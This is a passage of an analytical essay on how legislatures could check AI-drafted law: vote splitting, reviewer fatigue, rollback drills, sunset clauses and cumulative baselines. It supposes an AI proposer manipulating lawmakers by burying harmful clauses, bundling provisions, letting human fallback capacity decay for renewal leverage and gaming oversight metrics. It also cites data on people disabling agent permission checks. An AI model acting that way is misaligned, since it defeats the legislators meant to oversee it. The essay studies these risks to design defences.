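Separate votes can also help a proposer. In 1993 the US House passed President Clinton's budget and, three months later, the NAFTA trade agreement. Only 18 percent of members voted for both, according to Brams and colleagues. Democrats passed the budget without any Republican votes, while most Republicans supported NAFTA and most Democrats opposed it. A proposer who can predict votes well could deliberately design each item to win a different majority. Whether this harms the ratifiers depends on how they view the combined result.

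### What each extra vote costs

Separate items give ratifiers more choice only if they look at each one. In *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, Augenblick and Nicholson (2016) used a natural experiment in San Diego County. Some precincts had more local races than others, so the same proposition came further down the ballot for some voters. Voters who had already made more decisions were more likely to abstain or to use a shortcut, such as voting for the status quo or the first-listed candidate. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without this choice fatigue, abstentions would have been 8 percent lower and 6 percent of the propositions would have passed instead of failing.

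Other evidence is less worrying. Texas officials have drawn the order of propositions by lot since 1986, and those lower on the list did no worse. Stutzer, Baltensperger and Meier (2019), in *Overstrained Citizens?*, used data on more than 3,500 Swiss propositions. Voters knew most about a federal proposition when it was the only one on the ballot, and somewhat less when many cantonal votes fell on the same day. But they were no more likely to vote for the status quo, and the study found no consistent sign that longer ballots overtaxed them. Stutzer and colleagues caution that holding more votes at once than Switzerland has held could still do so. A flood bill with 300 items would far exceed the Swiss numbers.

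Tired voters in San Diego leaned towards no. When a legislature reviews AI-drafted law, wrongly rejecting a provision is often safer than wrongly approving it, unless the fallback is very bad. People who approve the actions of AI agents seem to lean towards yes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for its coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. In one mode, the agent asks permission before running individual commands, and users approved 97 percent of those requests. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent and attributed it to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. The agent can also present a plan before starting work, and users rejected 39 percent of those plans.

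A 97 percent approval rate could be sensible if nearly all the commands were safe, as most probably were. To find out whether people would notice a bad one, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

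These are the most direct figures available on how people review a long series of small AI proposals, but they come from far outside lawmaking. A command appears in the middle of other work and takes a second to approve, whereas legislators may have days to read an item and staff to help them. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic doesn't say that it randomized how late the dangerous command appeared, so testers who reached 50 requests may already have been quicker to click. The company also had a commercial reason to want the human figure to look poor, because it was comparing human approval with its own automated replacement, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands and which it has since made the default for most users.

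The gap between plans and single commands needs even more careful interpretation, because it doesn't come from a controlled comparison. Users see far fewer plans than commands. A plan also contains more to disagree with, and rejecting one may only mean "do it another way", which is closer to amending a bill than to voting it down. Still, the figures fit the plausible explanation that people engage with a proposal when it is large enough to have a clear purpose and stop engaging when it is split into fragments. If so, five substantial items would get more scrutiny than fifty clauses, even though fifty separate votes formally offer more choice.

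People who receive too many requests also find ways to avoid them. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A legislature with a crowded timetable can similarly agree to vote on a hundred items at once.

States with single-subject rules seem to enact more bills. CommonWealth Beacon's *Critics of the Legislature's productivity ignore a key legal distinction*, an opinion piece, notes that the four state legislatures that enacted the most bills in 2021 all have such a rule. Most states have one, so stronger evidence is that five of the seven legislatures without the rule were in the bottom tier. Other differences between the states could explain some of this, but one would also expect it if the rule made lawmakers split their work into more bills.

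### A proposer who drafts around the rule

A capable drafter could write the location-data clause into the flood relief scheme itself instead of leaving it forty pages away. Applicants would have to show that they were living in the flooded area, the agency would check this against their phone records, and auditors would need the records for five years. The relief as drafted would then depend on the data, so a divider who applied the legal test would find one item, even though a utility bill could have proved residence just as well.

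To catch this, the divider has to look beyond the text and work out whether the relief could be delivered some other way. It would help to treat two provisions as separable unless the proposer shows that neither can work alone. The divider could also ask a second drafter, human or AI, to write a bill that only gets money to flood victims. If the second draft has no location data in it, the dependency was the first drafter's choice. Drafting every bill twice used to take a lot of work. AI makes it easy, although the comparison is of little use if both drafts come from systems with the same tendencies.

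The proposer can also exploit the number and order of the items. An AI system can easily turn one bill into 300 genuine items and put the worst near the end. If legislators behaved like Anthropic's testers, this would cut the chance of any one legislator objecting from about one in six to one in twenty. Capping the number of items per session would limit this, and drawing the order by lot, as Texas does, would stop the proposer from choosing which item comes last.

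Neither remedy works when every item is harmless by itself. One item might let the relief agency keep location records for its audits, while another lets the police search any record that a public agency holds. A legislator could read both carefully and support both, because the harm comes only from their combination, which lets the police search the relief agency's location records.

American single-subject cases are an imperfect guide to AI-drafted policy because a routine AI-drafted regulation may have no opponents to scrutinize it. Initiative sponsors do write around the single-subject rule, but their opponents have lawyers and a strong motive to find a second subject. Marshfield notes that incumbent officials often use the rule to attack initiatives they dislike. Their motive may be partisan, but they still search the text for violations.

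### Splitting only on demand

A legislature could leave each bill whole unless a ratifier demands a separate vote on some part. Members of the US House can already demand such a vote on many motions, if each part would still make sense without the rest, but not on the final passage of a bill. The advantage is that nobody spends attention on moving the building-code office unless someone objects.

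A right to demand a split works only if someone notices the rider, but one member is enough. Suppose each of 60 legislators has a 5 percent chance of spotting a harmful clause, roughly the rate among Anthropic's testers late in a session. If every clause gets a routine vote without discussion, about three members will vote no and the clause will pass. If any member can force a separate debate, the chance that at least one of the 60 will spot the clause is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. This assumes that they read independently. If they all rely on the same AI-written summary and it omits the clause, the chance could be as low as 5 percent. The right therefore depends heavily on members having different sources of information.

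Opponents of a bill could also use the right to demand separate votes to stall it. A legislature could prevent that by limiting each member to a few demands a year, or by requiring that, say, a tenth of the members support each one. With a higher threshold, a lone objector has to persuade more colleagues to support a demand before they have heard the debate that would have persuaded them.

Once an AI-drafted bill is before the legislature, the proposer should have no say over which parts go to a vote. Marshfield suggests that initiative sponsors should be free to withdraw a measure if they dislike how a court has divided it. That is reasonable for citizens who have paid for a campaign, but it would let the proposer of an AI-drafted bill bundle again, by withdrawing the relief whenever the legislature split off the location data.

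Splitting on demand is probably the better general rule, mainly because members can hold more votes than they can follow closely. But some provisions are risky enough to need their own vote even when nobody asks for one. Marshfield proposes something similar for courts, which would be lenient with general policy and strict with measures that give special benefits to particular people or places. For AI-drafted law, the provisions that always get their own vote might include new powers to monitor or punish people, and anything that widens the role of the drafting system or the company that runs it. Someone still has to recognise these provisions, but that is easier than defining what counts as a single subject, and a member who thinks whoever divides the bill has missed one can demand a split.

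## Reversibility requirements and sunset clauses

Itemized votes let legislators choose what goes into a law, but some of its consequences appear only after it passes. Suppose the legislature passes the flood relief without the location-data clause, and an AI system starts deciding who gets the money. Two years later, members discover that the system turns away many people who qualify. Their options depend on whether the relief agency can still handle claims the way it did before the system.

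### Legal, practical and political reversibility

A change is legally reversible if someone has the right to repeal it. Almost all ordinary legislation qualifies, because one parliament usually can't bind the next. The main exceptions are constitutional amendments, some treaties, and contracts with heavy penalties for leaving.

Practical reversibility means that the old system still works or that people could restore it at a tolerable cost. If the agency has laid off its caseworkers and stored every claim in a format that only the new system can read, repealing the scheme would leave flood victims with no working claims system.

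A change is politically reversible if no new group has both a reason to block repeal and the power to do it. Repealing it could mean that the company that runs the system would lose its contract and that applicants who do well under it would lose money. These groups can block repeal without being a majority if they are organised and everyone else is only mildly annoyed by the change.

Britain's identity cards were reversible in all these ways. Parliament authorised the cards in 2006 and scrapped them in 2010, and officials destroyed the register a few months later. Only about 15,000 people had a card, and people could still prove their identity with a passport. If banks and hospitals had relied on the cards for ten years, the same short repeal Act would have severely disrupted their work.

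### What an open option is worth

Economists have a way to quantify the value of keeping a decision reversible. Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that it can be better to delay developing wild land even when the expected benefits exceed the costs, because the land can still be developed later but can't be made wild again. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if people are uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and they could learn something by waiting.

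In a two-period example, adopting the AI claims system now brings a gain of 3 in the first period. In the second, the system yields either +10 or −8 with equal probability, and by then everyone knows which. If the legislature waits, it gains nothing in the first period and adopts the system in the second only if the payoff will be +10.

| Choice in the first period | Total if it goes well | Total if it goes badly | Expected value |
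|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt, no way back | 13 | −5 | 4 |
| Wait, then decide | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Adopt, leaving costs 2 | 13 | 1 | 7 |
| Adopt, leaving costs 7 | 13 | −4 | 4.5 |

Someone who ignored the chance to learn would adopt at once, because adopting now is worth 4 and adopting blind in the second period is worth only 1. Learning raises the value of waiting from 1 to 5, so the quasi-option value is 4 and waiting becomes the better choice. Adopting now with the option to exit at a cost of c has an expected value of 8 − c/2, which is better than both waiting and adopting without an exit as long as c is below 6. A reversibility requirement could use a figure like this as its limit on exit costs.

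The example assumes that the legislature learns as much by waiting as by trying, which is true if a neighbouring country is testing the same system. If nobody is, the legislature learns nothing by waiting, so waiting is worth only 1 and a trial that is easy to reverse becomes much more attractive. Delay can also be irreversible, as when a town postpones building a flood wall and is then flooded.

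The option also depends on accurate information about a law's effects. If the review at the end of the first period misses half of the bad outcomes, waiting is worth only 3, less than adopting irreversibly at once. Under the Emirati plan, the system that drafts laws would also track their effects, so lawmakers could have the right to reverse a law but never learn that they should use it.

### Skill loss among doctors who work with AI

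Practical reversibility can decline even when nobody loses a job. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies, camera examinations of the bowel, at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. Doctors still did some examinations without the AI, and the researchers compared these with examinations from before it arrived. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study covered 1,443 unaided examinations by 19 doctors. All of them had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news site.

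A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients or a heavier workload. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against blaming AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) treats the result as a signal worth testing, because it comes from a single study of this kind.

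A Norwegian trial has since tested something close to it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before the AI and 27.2 percent after it. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate.

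The Polish doctors were still using AI for their other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. Their estimate for experienced doctors is precise enough to make a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians never lost any skill because they didn't rely on the AI. They found no more polyps with it than without it.

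Even a temporary dip matters for reversibility, because it would come just when a government switches a system off. These doctors were also better placed to keep their skills than a caseworker whose job goes to an AI system. They still held the camera and searched the bowel at every examination, while the caseworker stops deciding claims altogether. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower loss, anticipatory disinvestment, in which people stop training for work that they expect AI to take over. This would be harder to reverse than the decline in an endoscopist's skills, who may recover in a few months, because an agency can't recall caseworkers who never trained.

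### Testing whether people can undo a measure

At a minimum, a legislature could require an exit plan that lists what the agency would have to restore, who would do it, how long it would take and what it would cost. The plan should estimate the cost of exit over the measure's whole life, because that cost tends to rise. A year after the claims system starts, most of the old caseworkers are still in the area and remember the rules, but after five years many have retired or moved on.

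Plans can be wrong, so the agency should also hold rollback drills. Once a year it could turn the system off in one district for a month and decide claims the old way. The colonoscopy studies suggest checking the results on the first day and again at the end of the month, since people who are merely rusty will improve in that time, unlike those who have lost the skill.

A drill requires keeping some human staff in reserve. Suppose the agency gets 1,000 claims a day and used to have 200 caseworkers who decided five each. A reserve of 40 could decide 200 a day. If the agency needs 60 working days to hire and train the rest, a backlog of 48,000 claims will build up in the meantime. With a reserve of 100, the backlog would be 30,000. It is much better for legislators to debate whether flood victims should bear a queue of that length, and how much to spend on salaries to shorten it, than to debate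 whether the scheme is "reversible".

The reserve caseworkers should decide real claims, because people who only stand by lose their skills. If the 40 caseworkers decide a fifth of all claims, drawn at random, they stay in practice. Their decisions also provide reliable information for judging whether to use the option to reverse the policy. If they approve 70 percent of their claims and the AI system approves 50 percent of similar ones, the gap needs to be explained.

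None of this measures political reversibility. An exit plan can name the groups that would lose from repeal, but nobody can rehearse their opposition.

### Who certifies the way back

In a post on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, the independent researcher Lucas Assis proposes a constitution for a world shared by humans and advanced AI. Its Article 0 requires "Proportional Reversibility", meaning that undoing a decision must be no harder than making it, adjusted for how far and how fast the decision reaches. Before any act of government takes effect, a "Differential Rollback Engine" works out how to reverse it. If there is no way to do so, the act can't go ahead. Assis accepts that nobody could put the constitution into practice today.

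Working out how to reverse an action before taking it is a good idea, because afterwards the proposer has a strong incentive to conclude that it is too late. The cost rule, which ties the allowed cost of reversal to the cost of adoption, is harder to defend. It would rightly stop an agency from deleting its old case files, since deletion costs almost nothing and restoring them would be very expensive. But it would allow a system that costs $500 million to install and $500 million to remove, and a proposer could raise the limit on removal costs by making installation more expensive. In the two-period example, the limit on the exit cost depended on the benefits and the odds, not on the cost of adoption.

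A strict rule would also block some worthwhile measures, such as demolishing an unsafe dam, though a legislature could allow these with a larger majority. Assis's design makes Article 0 itself unamendable, so it would be the one decision that nobody could reverse.

If the AI system that drafts a measure also calculates its exit cost, it is certifying its own proposal. The agency and the vendor are not much better placed to do the calculation, since both want the measure to pass. A public audit office has less to gain, but it may lack the staff to check a long technical plan and might ask another AI system to do it.

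Estimates of exit costs might be more honest if the government made the vendor put up the stated amount in advance, much as American states require mining companies to post bonds for cleaning up a site before they dig. Mining bonds have often been too small, though, because someone has to estimate the cleanup cost before there is anything to clean up. Drills depend less on forecasts. An auditor can check whether people in the test district got their money that month without understanding the claims system. This helps when the drafter is more capable than the auditor, although the drafter could still bias the result if it chose the district or the month.

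### How a sunset clause shifts the burden

A law with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters assemble a majority to renew it, whereas an ordinary law stays in force until its opponents assemble a majority to repeal it. This matters because a bill can get stuck in many places. A committee chair may never schedule it, a second chamber may disagree, or a president may veto it. These obstacles normally hinder repeal, but under a sunset clause they hinder renewal instead. In a single chamber that voted on every law every year, a sunset clause would make no difference. If support for a law fell from 55 members out of 100 to 48, the other 52 could end it either by repealing it or by refusing to renew it.

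Sunset clauses help ratifiers more when they lack directive power and so can't propose a repeal themselves. Without a sunset clause, they could approve a measure in 2027, regret it in 2028 and never get to vote on it again. This is probably the best argument for putting such clauses in AI-drafted law. Experience in the US Congress or UK Parliament can't fully test it, because members there can write their own repeal bills.

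### Tax cuts that were meant to expire

Budget Counsel's *Cyclopedia of Congressional Budget Law* explains that the Senate's Byrd Rule kept the US tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 temporary. Congress had passed them using a fast-track budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and the rule stops such bills from adding to the deficit beyond the years that the budget plan covers. The expiry dates did not reflect a plan to check whether the tax cuts had worked.

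Congress extended the cuts once, to the end of 2012. The Tax Policy Center's *What did the American Taxpayer Relief Act of 2012 do?* estimates that letting all the temporary tax provisions lapse would have cost taxpayers more than $500 billion in 2013 and raised taxes for roughly 90 percent of Americans. Spending cuts were due at the same time, and the Congressional Budget Office projected that the combination would probably cause another recession, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The “Fiscal Cliff” and the American Taxpayer Relief Act of 2012*. The tax provisions expired on December 31, but two days later a new law restored most of them retroactively, so only people with high incomes saw their income tax change.

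That law made 82 percent of the cuts permanent, measured by ten-year cost, according to *Budget Deal Makes Permanent 82 Percent of President Bush's Tax Cuts* (Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, 2013). The other 18 percent, worth $624 billion, consisted of cuts for people with high incomes and large estates. The expiry date therefore had some effect, because if the original cuts had been permanent, President Obama would have needed a Republican House to vote for a plain tax increase. A temporary payroll tax cut also lapsed at the end of 2012, and Congress didn't revive it.

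The 2017 tax cuts followed much the same path. Many were due to expire at the end of 2025, and a law of July 2025 made most of those permanent. Muresianu and Cluggish, in *One Big Beautiful Bill Does Better with Permanence*, call the approaching expiry "a central reason" that Congress passed the law, and estimate that 62 percent of taxpayers would otherwise have faced an increase. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) reports that the law also ended many clean-energy tax credits early, taxed some money transfers abroad and raised the government's borrowing limit by $5 trillion. A member of Congress who only wanted to spare constituents a tax increase had to vote for these provisions too.

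The law also created new deductions for tips, overtime and car loans that expire at the end of 2028, which sets the next deadline. Muresianu and Cluggish object to temporary tax law in general because households and businesses can't plan around it. The same objection would apply to temporary AI-drafted rules that people have to build or invest under.

These dates are good evidence of what happens when the deadline arrives for something most people have come to rely on. We can't learn much from them about whether reviews work, because none came with a formal review.

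### Reviews in Texas

Texas pairs each agency's sunset date with a review. Since 1977, a Sunset Advisory Commission of ten legislators and two members of the public has examined about 130 state agencies, each usually once every 12 years. Its staff study whether Texas still needs an agency and how it could work better. The agency closes on a set date unless the Legislature passes a bill to continue it.

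The Legislature has abolished or merged dozens of agencies this way, many of them small, and has kept most of the rest with changes. The deadline has therefore led mainly to amendments. That is a respectable result, but it depends on legislators being able to rewrite the renewal bill. Ratifiers who could only accept or reject an AI system's renewal text would lose most of the benefit.

In 2017, Texas's lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, also used a sunset deadline as leverage. Patrick, who presided over the state Senate, held back the bill that would have kept the Texas Medical Board from expiring. The board licenses doctors, so legislators could not let it lapse. Patrick wanted a special session on property taxes and on a bill about which bathrooms transgender people could use, and the governor called one. The Legislature renewed the board, and the bathroom bill died in the House.

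### Expiry for laws already on the books

Two governments have tried to attach expiry dates to existing law in bulk. In September 2022, UK ministers introduced a bill under which most of the EU law that Britain had kept after Brexit would lapse at the end of 2023 unless ministers chose to keep it. Officials had listed about 2,400 such laws at first, but by May 2023 they had found about 4,800. That month Kemi Badenoch, the business secretary, dropped the automatic expiry and replaced it with a list of about 600 laws to revoke. She said departments had been putting their effort into preserving EU law rather than reforming it.

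In April 2025, President Trump ordered ten US agencies and subagencies to put expiry dates on their energy regulations. Under the White House's *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, existing rules would lapse after a year unless the agency took public comments and found an extension warranted. Each extension could last up to five years, with no limit on the number of extensions. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Pushes the Reset Button on America's Energy Regulations* (2025) promised that rules without an extension would expire by September 30, 2026.

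The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's rule was much tamer. *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled Zero-Based Budgeting to Unleash American Energy* (2025) explains that the commission chose 53 provisions it considered outdated, duplicative or seldom used, and left out those it needed to carry out its legal duties. One of the 53 had governed a transition that ended in 2005, and seventeen others dealt with parts of a law that Congress had already repealed. Crowell & Moring's *FERC Sunsets 53 Administrative Regulations* mentions a requirement to file notices on floppy disks. Except for one provision that drew an objection, the rule took effect on December 5, 2025, so its one-year period extended past the White House's deadline.

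The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version took effect in January 2026. *The Sunset Rule* (2026) reports that the commission had planned to put an expiry date on its rule for assessing aircraft impacts on reactors, but withdrew that part after critical comments. The Department of Energy issued its rule in May 2026 and withdrew all of it on July 9. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) describes one objection, that regulations could expire automatically even if the department never held the comment periods it had promised. An identical proposal is still pending.

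In both countries, officials ended up picking out the laws they were happy to lose, which they could have done without an expiry date. An AI system might well have found all 4,800 British laws in a few days, removing the obstacle that sank the plan. But a law could still disappear without anyone deciding that it should, which is the objection to the Energy Department's rule. Bulk expiry also lets whoever controls the renewals repeal laws by doing nothing, and ratifiers have no vote on that. A sunset clause that legislators attach to a new measure doesn't have this defect, because they approve the expiry along with the measure.

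Trump's order allows the White House budget director to exempt new rules that reduce regulation overall, so the work of renewal falls mainly on people who favour regulation. An AI proposer that drafted the general law on sunsets could write similar exemptions for measures it favoured.

### The renewal load

Every sunset clause creates a future vote, and the number of these votes each year grows over time. Suppose that from year 0 a legislature passes N new measures a year, each with a life of L years, and renews every one. In year T, the measures due for renewal are those first passed in years T − L, T − 2L and so on back to the start. That makes N × floor(T/L) renewals that year, where floor means rounding down to a whole number.

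With 200 new measures a year, each lasting five years, the first 200 come up for renewal in year 5. In year 20, the measures from years 0, 5, 10 and 15 are all due, so the legislature faces 800 renewals as well as 200 new measures. If it has 1,000 hours a year for this work, its time per measure falls from five hours at the start to one hour in year 20. Texas, for comparison, reviews about 11 agencies a year.

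A longer life helps, but it leaves bad measures in force for longer:

| Life of each measure | Renewals in year 20 |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 2,000 |
| 5 years | 800 |
| 10 years | 400 |
| 20 years | 200 |

Refusing some renewals helps only modestly. If legislators renew four-fifths of the measures each time, the number up for renewal in year 20 is 200 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512), or about 590. AI drafting would increase that number. If making a law took 70 percent less time, as the Emirati government hopes, the same officials could produce more than three times as many. With 600 new measures a year, all of them renewed each time, 2,400 would come up for renewal in year 20. Only a limit on total volume would stop the growth at its source.

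Legislators' attention would be limited even if AI also prepared the reviews quickly, and a legislature with 800 renewals to consider will be tempted to pass them in one bill. Congress did roughly that with its tax cuts, and it had far fewer to renew. It would be better to reserve sunset clauses for measures that are risky or hard to judge in advance. If one measure in ten had a clause, 80 would come up for renewal in year 20, few enough for a legislature to read.

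### When expiry becomes a threat

Suppose the ratifiers value the AI claims system at 1, with the old caseworkers at 0. Five years later, the caseworkers have gone and the sunset date is close. If the scheme expires, flood victims will get no decisions for months, an outcome the ratifiers value at −8. The proposer offers a renewal bill with unwelcome additions. The ratifiers will accept it as long as the additions reduce its value by less than 9, because the package is then still worth more to them than letting the scheme expire.

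More generally, if expiry and the return to the old way are worth −c, the proposer can add harm of up to 1 + c. A well-practised reserve that cuts c to 2 lowers the limit from 9 to 3. Without a sunset clause, the ratifiers could have refused any harmful addition and kept the scheme. Romer and Rosenthal saw this danger in regular expiry for federal programmes.

The same sums give the proposer a reason to let the old way decay. An AI system that its developers reward for getting renewals approved would do better if the reserve shrank and the exit plan went out of date. It could bring this about without sabotaging anything, by recommending a small saving on staff each year and estimating the amount correctly every time.

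A standstill period would weaken the threat. If a renewal bill failed, the scheme would continue unchanged for, say, 18 months while the agency rebuilt the previous process or drafters prepared another text. The ratifiers could then refuse the additions without much immediate disruption, as Oregon's safety net kept schools open after a lost vote. The standstill should be allowed only once, or the scheme becomes permanent by default. The ratifiers also need to know c well before the deadline, so the agency should hold a full drill at least a year ahead. If the drill fails, legislators would do better to postpone the expiry on the existing terms and pay for new caseworkers than to bargain over a renewal they can't refuse.

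## Reviewing the cumulative effect of many measures

Rollback drills and sunset clauses deal with one measure at a time. Suppose the flood relief agency's exit plan relies on rehiring 300 retired caseworkers, and the exit plans for the AI systems that handle housing, licences and tax appeals rely on the same 300. Each plan would work alone, but the government could carry out only one of them. A cumulative-effect review can catch a problem like this.

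### How small decisions add up

In the 1950s a passenger railway was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all weather. It was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway lost money on the line and closed it in May 1959. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts that the closure dismayed the commuters, although their own choices had caused it.

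Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, called this the "tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 essay of that name. If a hundred customers each choose x, the market delivers a hundred times x, but the same customers might have voted against that total if asked. Someone who took the bus on a fine day was choosing only how to travel that day, and assumed that the train would still be there in a blizzard. Kahn proposed asking residents how much they would pledge each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. If they would pledge more than they had been spending on fares, as Kahn thought he would have, the closure was a market failure.

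Kahn's travellers complicate what the take-it-or-leave-it model implied, that small steps can't harm a single ratifier who pays full attention. The travellers could have paid full attention to every trip and still lost the railway, because no single trip made a noticeable difference to its survival. Legislators can be in the same position when the harm depends on the total effect of many decisions and arrives late. Suppose twenty agencies, one after another, hand their routine claims to AI and stop hiring junior caseworkers. Each decision looks harmless because the agency can still recruit experienced people from the others. After the twentieth, nobody is training caseworkers, but the shortage appears only ten years later, when the senior ones retire.

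### Leading a majority step by step

A legislature is also vulnerable because a different majority can approve each step. Suppose policies differ on two or more dimensions, such as how much to spend and how much to automate, and each voter prefers whichever policy is closer to their ideal. Except in rare cases where the voters' ideals balance around a single point, every policy loses to some other policy in a majority vote. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that whoever sets the agenda can then lead the voters from any policy to any other through a series of majority votes, even to one that every voter likes less than the starting policy.

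For example, three legislators represent regions that each have 10 caseworkers with the power to overrule the AI claims system. Each legislator wants as many caseworkers as possible at home and doesn't care about the other regions. (McKelvey's proof uses voters with ideal points, but the same thing happens here.) The proposer wants as few caseworkers as possible and offers three plans in turn:

| Plan | North | Centre | South | Who votes for it |
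|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 10 | |
| Plan 1 | 11 | 11 | 0 | North, Centre |
| Plan 2 | 12 | 0 | 1 | North, South |
| Plan 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Centre, South |

Every plan wins by two votes to one, and the two regions that support it each gain a caseworker. After three votes, the country has 3 caseworkers instead of 30, and all three regions are worse off than at the start.

A final vote between Plan 3 and the starting point would fail by three votes to none. More generally, if the end result has to beat the starting point, two of the regions must end up with at least 11 caseworkers each, so the proposer can't get the total below 22. Comparing the end result with a fixed baseline prevents the total from collapsing to 3, although the third region could still lose all its caseworkers.

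Real legislatures are more stable than this, and the economist Gordon Tullock asked why. One answer, from the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, is that committees and rules of procedure limit which proposals can reach a vote. Legislators also look ahead. North would hesitate over Plan 1 if it expected Plan 3 to follow. McKelvey's result therefore describes ordinary politics poorly, but it is a reasonable warning about a single proposer who drafts most of the bills and decides their order. A committee chair would struggle to work out the right sequence for 100 members on a dozen dimensions, but an AI system with their voting records might be able to.

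### The parts of a review

A cumulative-effect review needs a fixed baseline, a measured quantity, a running ledger, a threshold and a consequence for crossing it. For flood relief, the baseline could be January 2027, when caseworkers could still decide every claim without AI. The quantity would be the share of claims they could decide without AI today, as quickly and as accurately as they did then. The ledger would list every measure that might change this share, with its date, the effect its drafter predicted and, later, the effect inspectors found.

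The legislature might set the threshold at 80 percent. If the share fell below that, no measure that would reduce it further could take effect until the legislature had voted on the combined change since January 2027. The pause should have no time limit, because otherwise a proposer could wait for it to expire.

The legislature should vote on the whole series, not only on the measure that crossed the threshold. If that was the twelfth measure, it might be the most useful one, and the fourth might be a mistake that nobody noticed at the time, so legislators need to be able to undo the fourth and keep the twelfth. A proposer could also arrange for the twelfth measure to be urgent, such as an upgrade the agency needs before the rainy season, which would put pressure on legislators to approve the other eleven with it. Legislators could avoid this by allowing the urgent measure for a few months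 while they consider the rest.

### Why the baseline must not move

Suppose forty measures each cut human decision-making by 2 percent of whatever is left. Afterwards, about 45 percent (0.98^40) remains. A reviewer who compares each measure with the situation just before it never sees a loss of more than 2 percent.

An annual review doesn't solve this if it starts afresh every January. With ten measures a year, the figures would be:

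| Measures so far | Loss since last January | Loss since the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 18% |
| 20 | 18% | 33% |
| 30 | 18% | 45% |
| 40 | 18% | 55% |

If the threshold is a loss of 20 percent, an annual review that compares each year only with the one before never triggers a vote, even though more than half of human decision-making disappears in four years. The twelfth measure crosses the threshold early in the second year if losses are counted from the original baseline.

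Baselines also shift without anyone intending it. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly pointed out in 1995 that each generation of researchers tended to treat the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, and so underestimated how much had been lost. A legislator who arrives in 2031 will probably treat that year's level of automation as normal. Writing the baseline into law guards against forgetting, but the choice of year still matters. When the United States pledged in 2021 to halve its greenhouse gas emissions by 2030, it measured the cut from 2005, when its emissions were near their peak, rather than from 1990, as the European Union does. Measured from 1990, the same 2030 emissions would have been a smaller cut.

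A legislature can keep a fixed baseline without committing itself to the conditions of 2027 forever. If legislators look at the whole change and decide that they like it, they should lower the threshold, say from 80 percent to 60, and keep counting from 2027. If they reset the count to zero, the next legislators will vote on a loss of 20 percent when the total loss since 2027 is over a third.

The law also has to define what the 2 percent is measured against. If each measure removed 2 percent of the original amount instead of 2 percent of the remainder, only 20 percent would be left after forty measures.

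### What to measure

Whether people can take decisions back from AI matters more than how many it makes, though the number is easy to count. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A city could let AI set all its traffic lights and still be able to take them back next week, while a city that delegates only a tenth of its decisions could struggle to reclaim them if no human expert remains in that field.

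The share of decisions that people can still make unaided is a more relevant measure. The rollback drills described earlier can measure it if several agencies hold them in the same month. If the drills were held at different times, each agency could borrow the same 300 retired caseworkers in turn, and the drills wouldn't show that the agencies rely on one shared list.

Reviewers could also use the cost of taking functions back, which has the advantage of a common unit. But adding up separate estimates can understate the total. If four agencies each budget for rehiring the same 300 people, their estimates omit the cost of finding and training the other 900 they would need.

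A much broader indicator is the share of US GDP that goes to labour. Kulveit and colleagues note that it has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century, and expect it to fall towards zero if AI replaces human work. A drafter would find this share hard to manipulate. But it is too remote from any particular law to show legislators which law to change, and people could lose a good deal of political influence before it moved. In the milder scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, rapid economic growth hides this loss of influence.

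Keeping these quantities separate in the ledger, each with its own threshold, is clumsier than combining them into one index of human control, but it prevents a gain on one from hiding a loss on another. With a single index, a proposer could offset the end of human review in asylum cases by returning thousands of parking appeals to people. Measurement is also a problem. Sienicki and Sienicki use an expression of this kind, the capabilities of AI minus society's capacity to control it, but treat it as shorthand because neither quantity has an agreed measure.

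Even a single count can be gamed in similar ways. If the law protects the share of decisions that people make, an AI drafter can keep that share high by creating many trivial decisions for them. The count should therefore weight decisions by what is at stake, and the legislature should set the weights before counting begins.

### How fast a measure can move, and who does the rating

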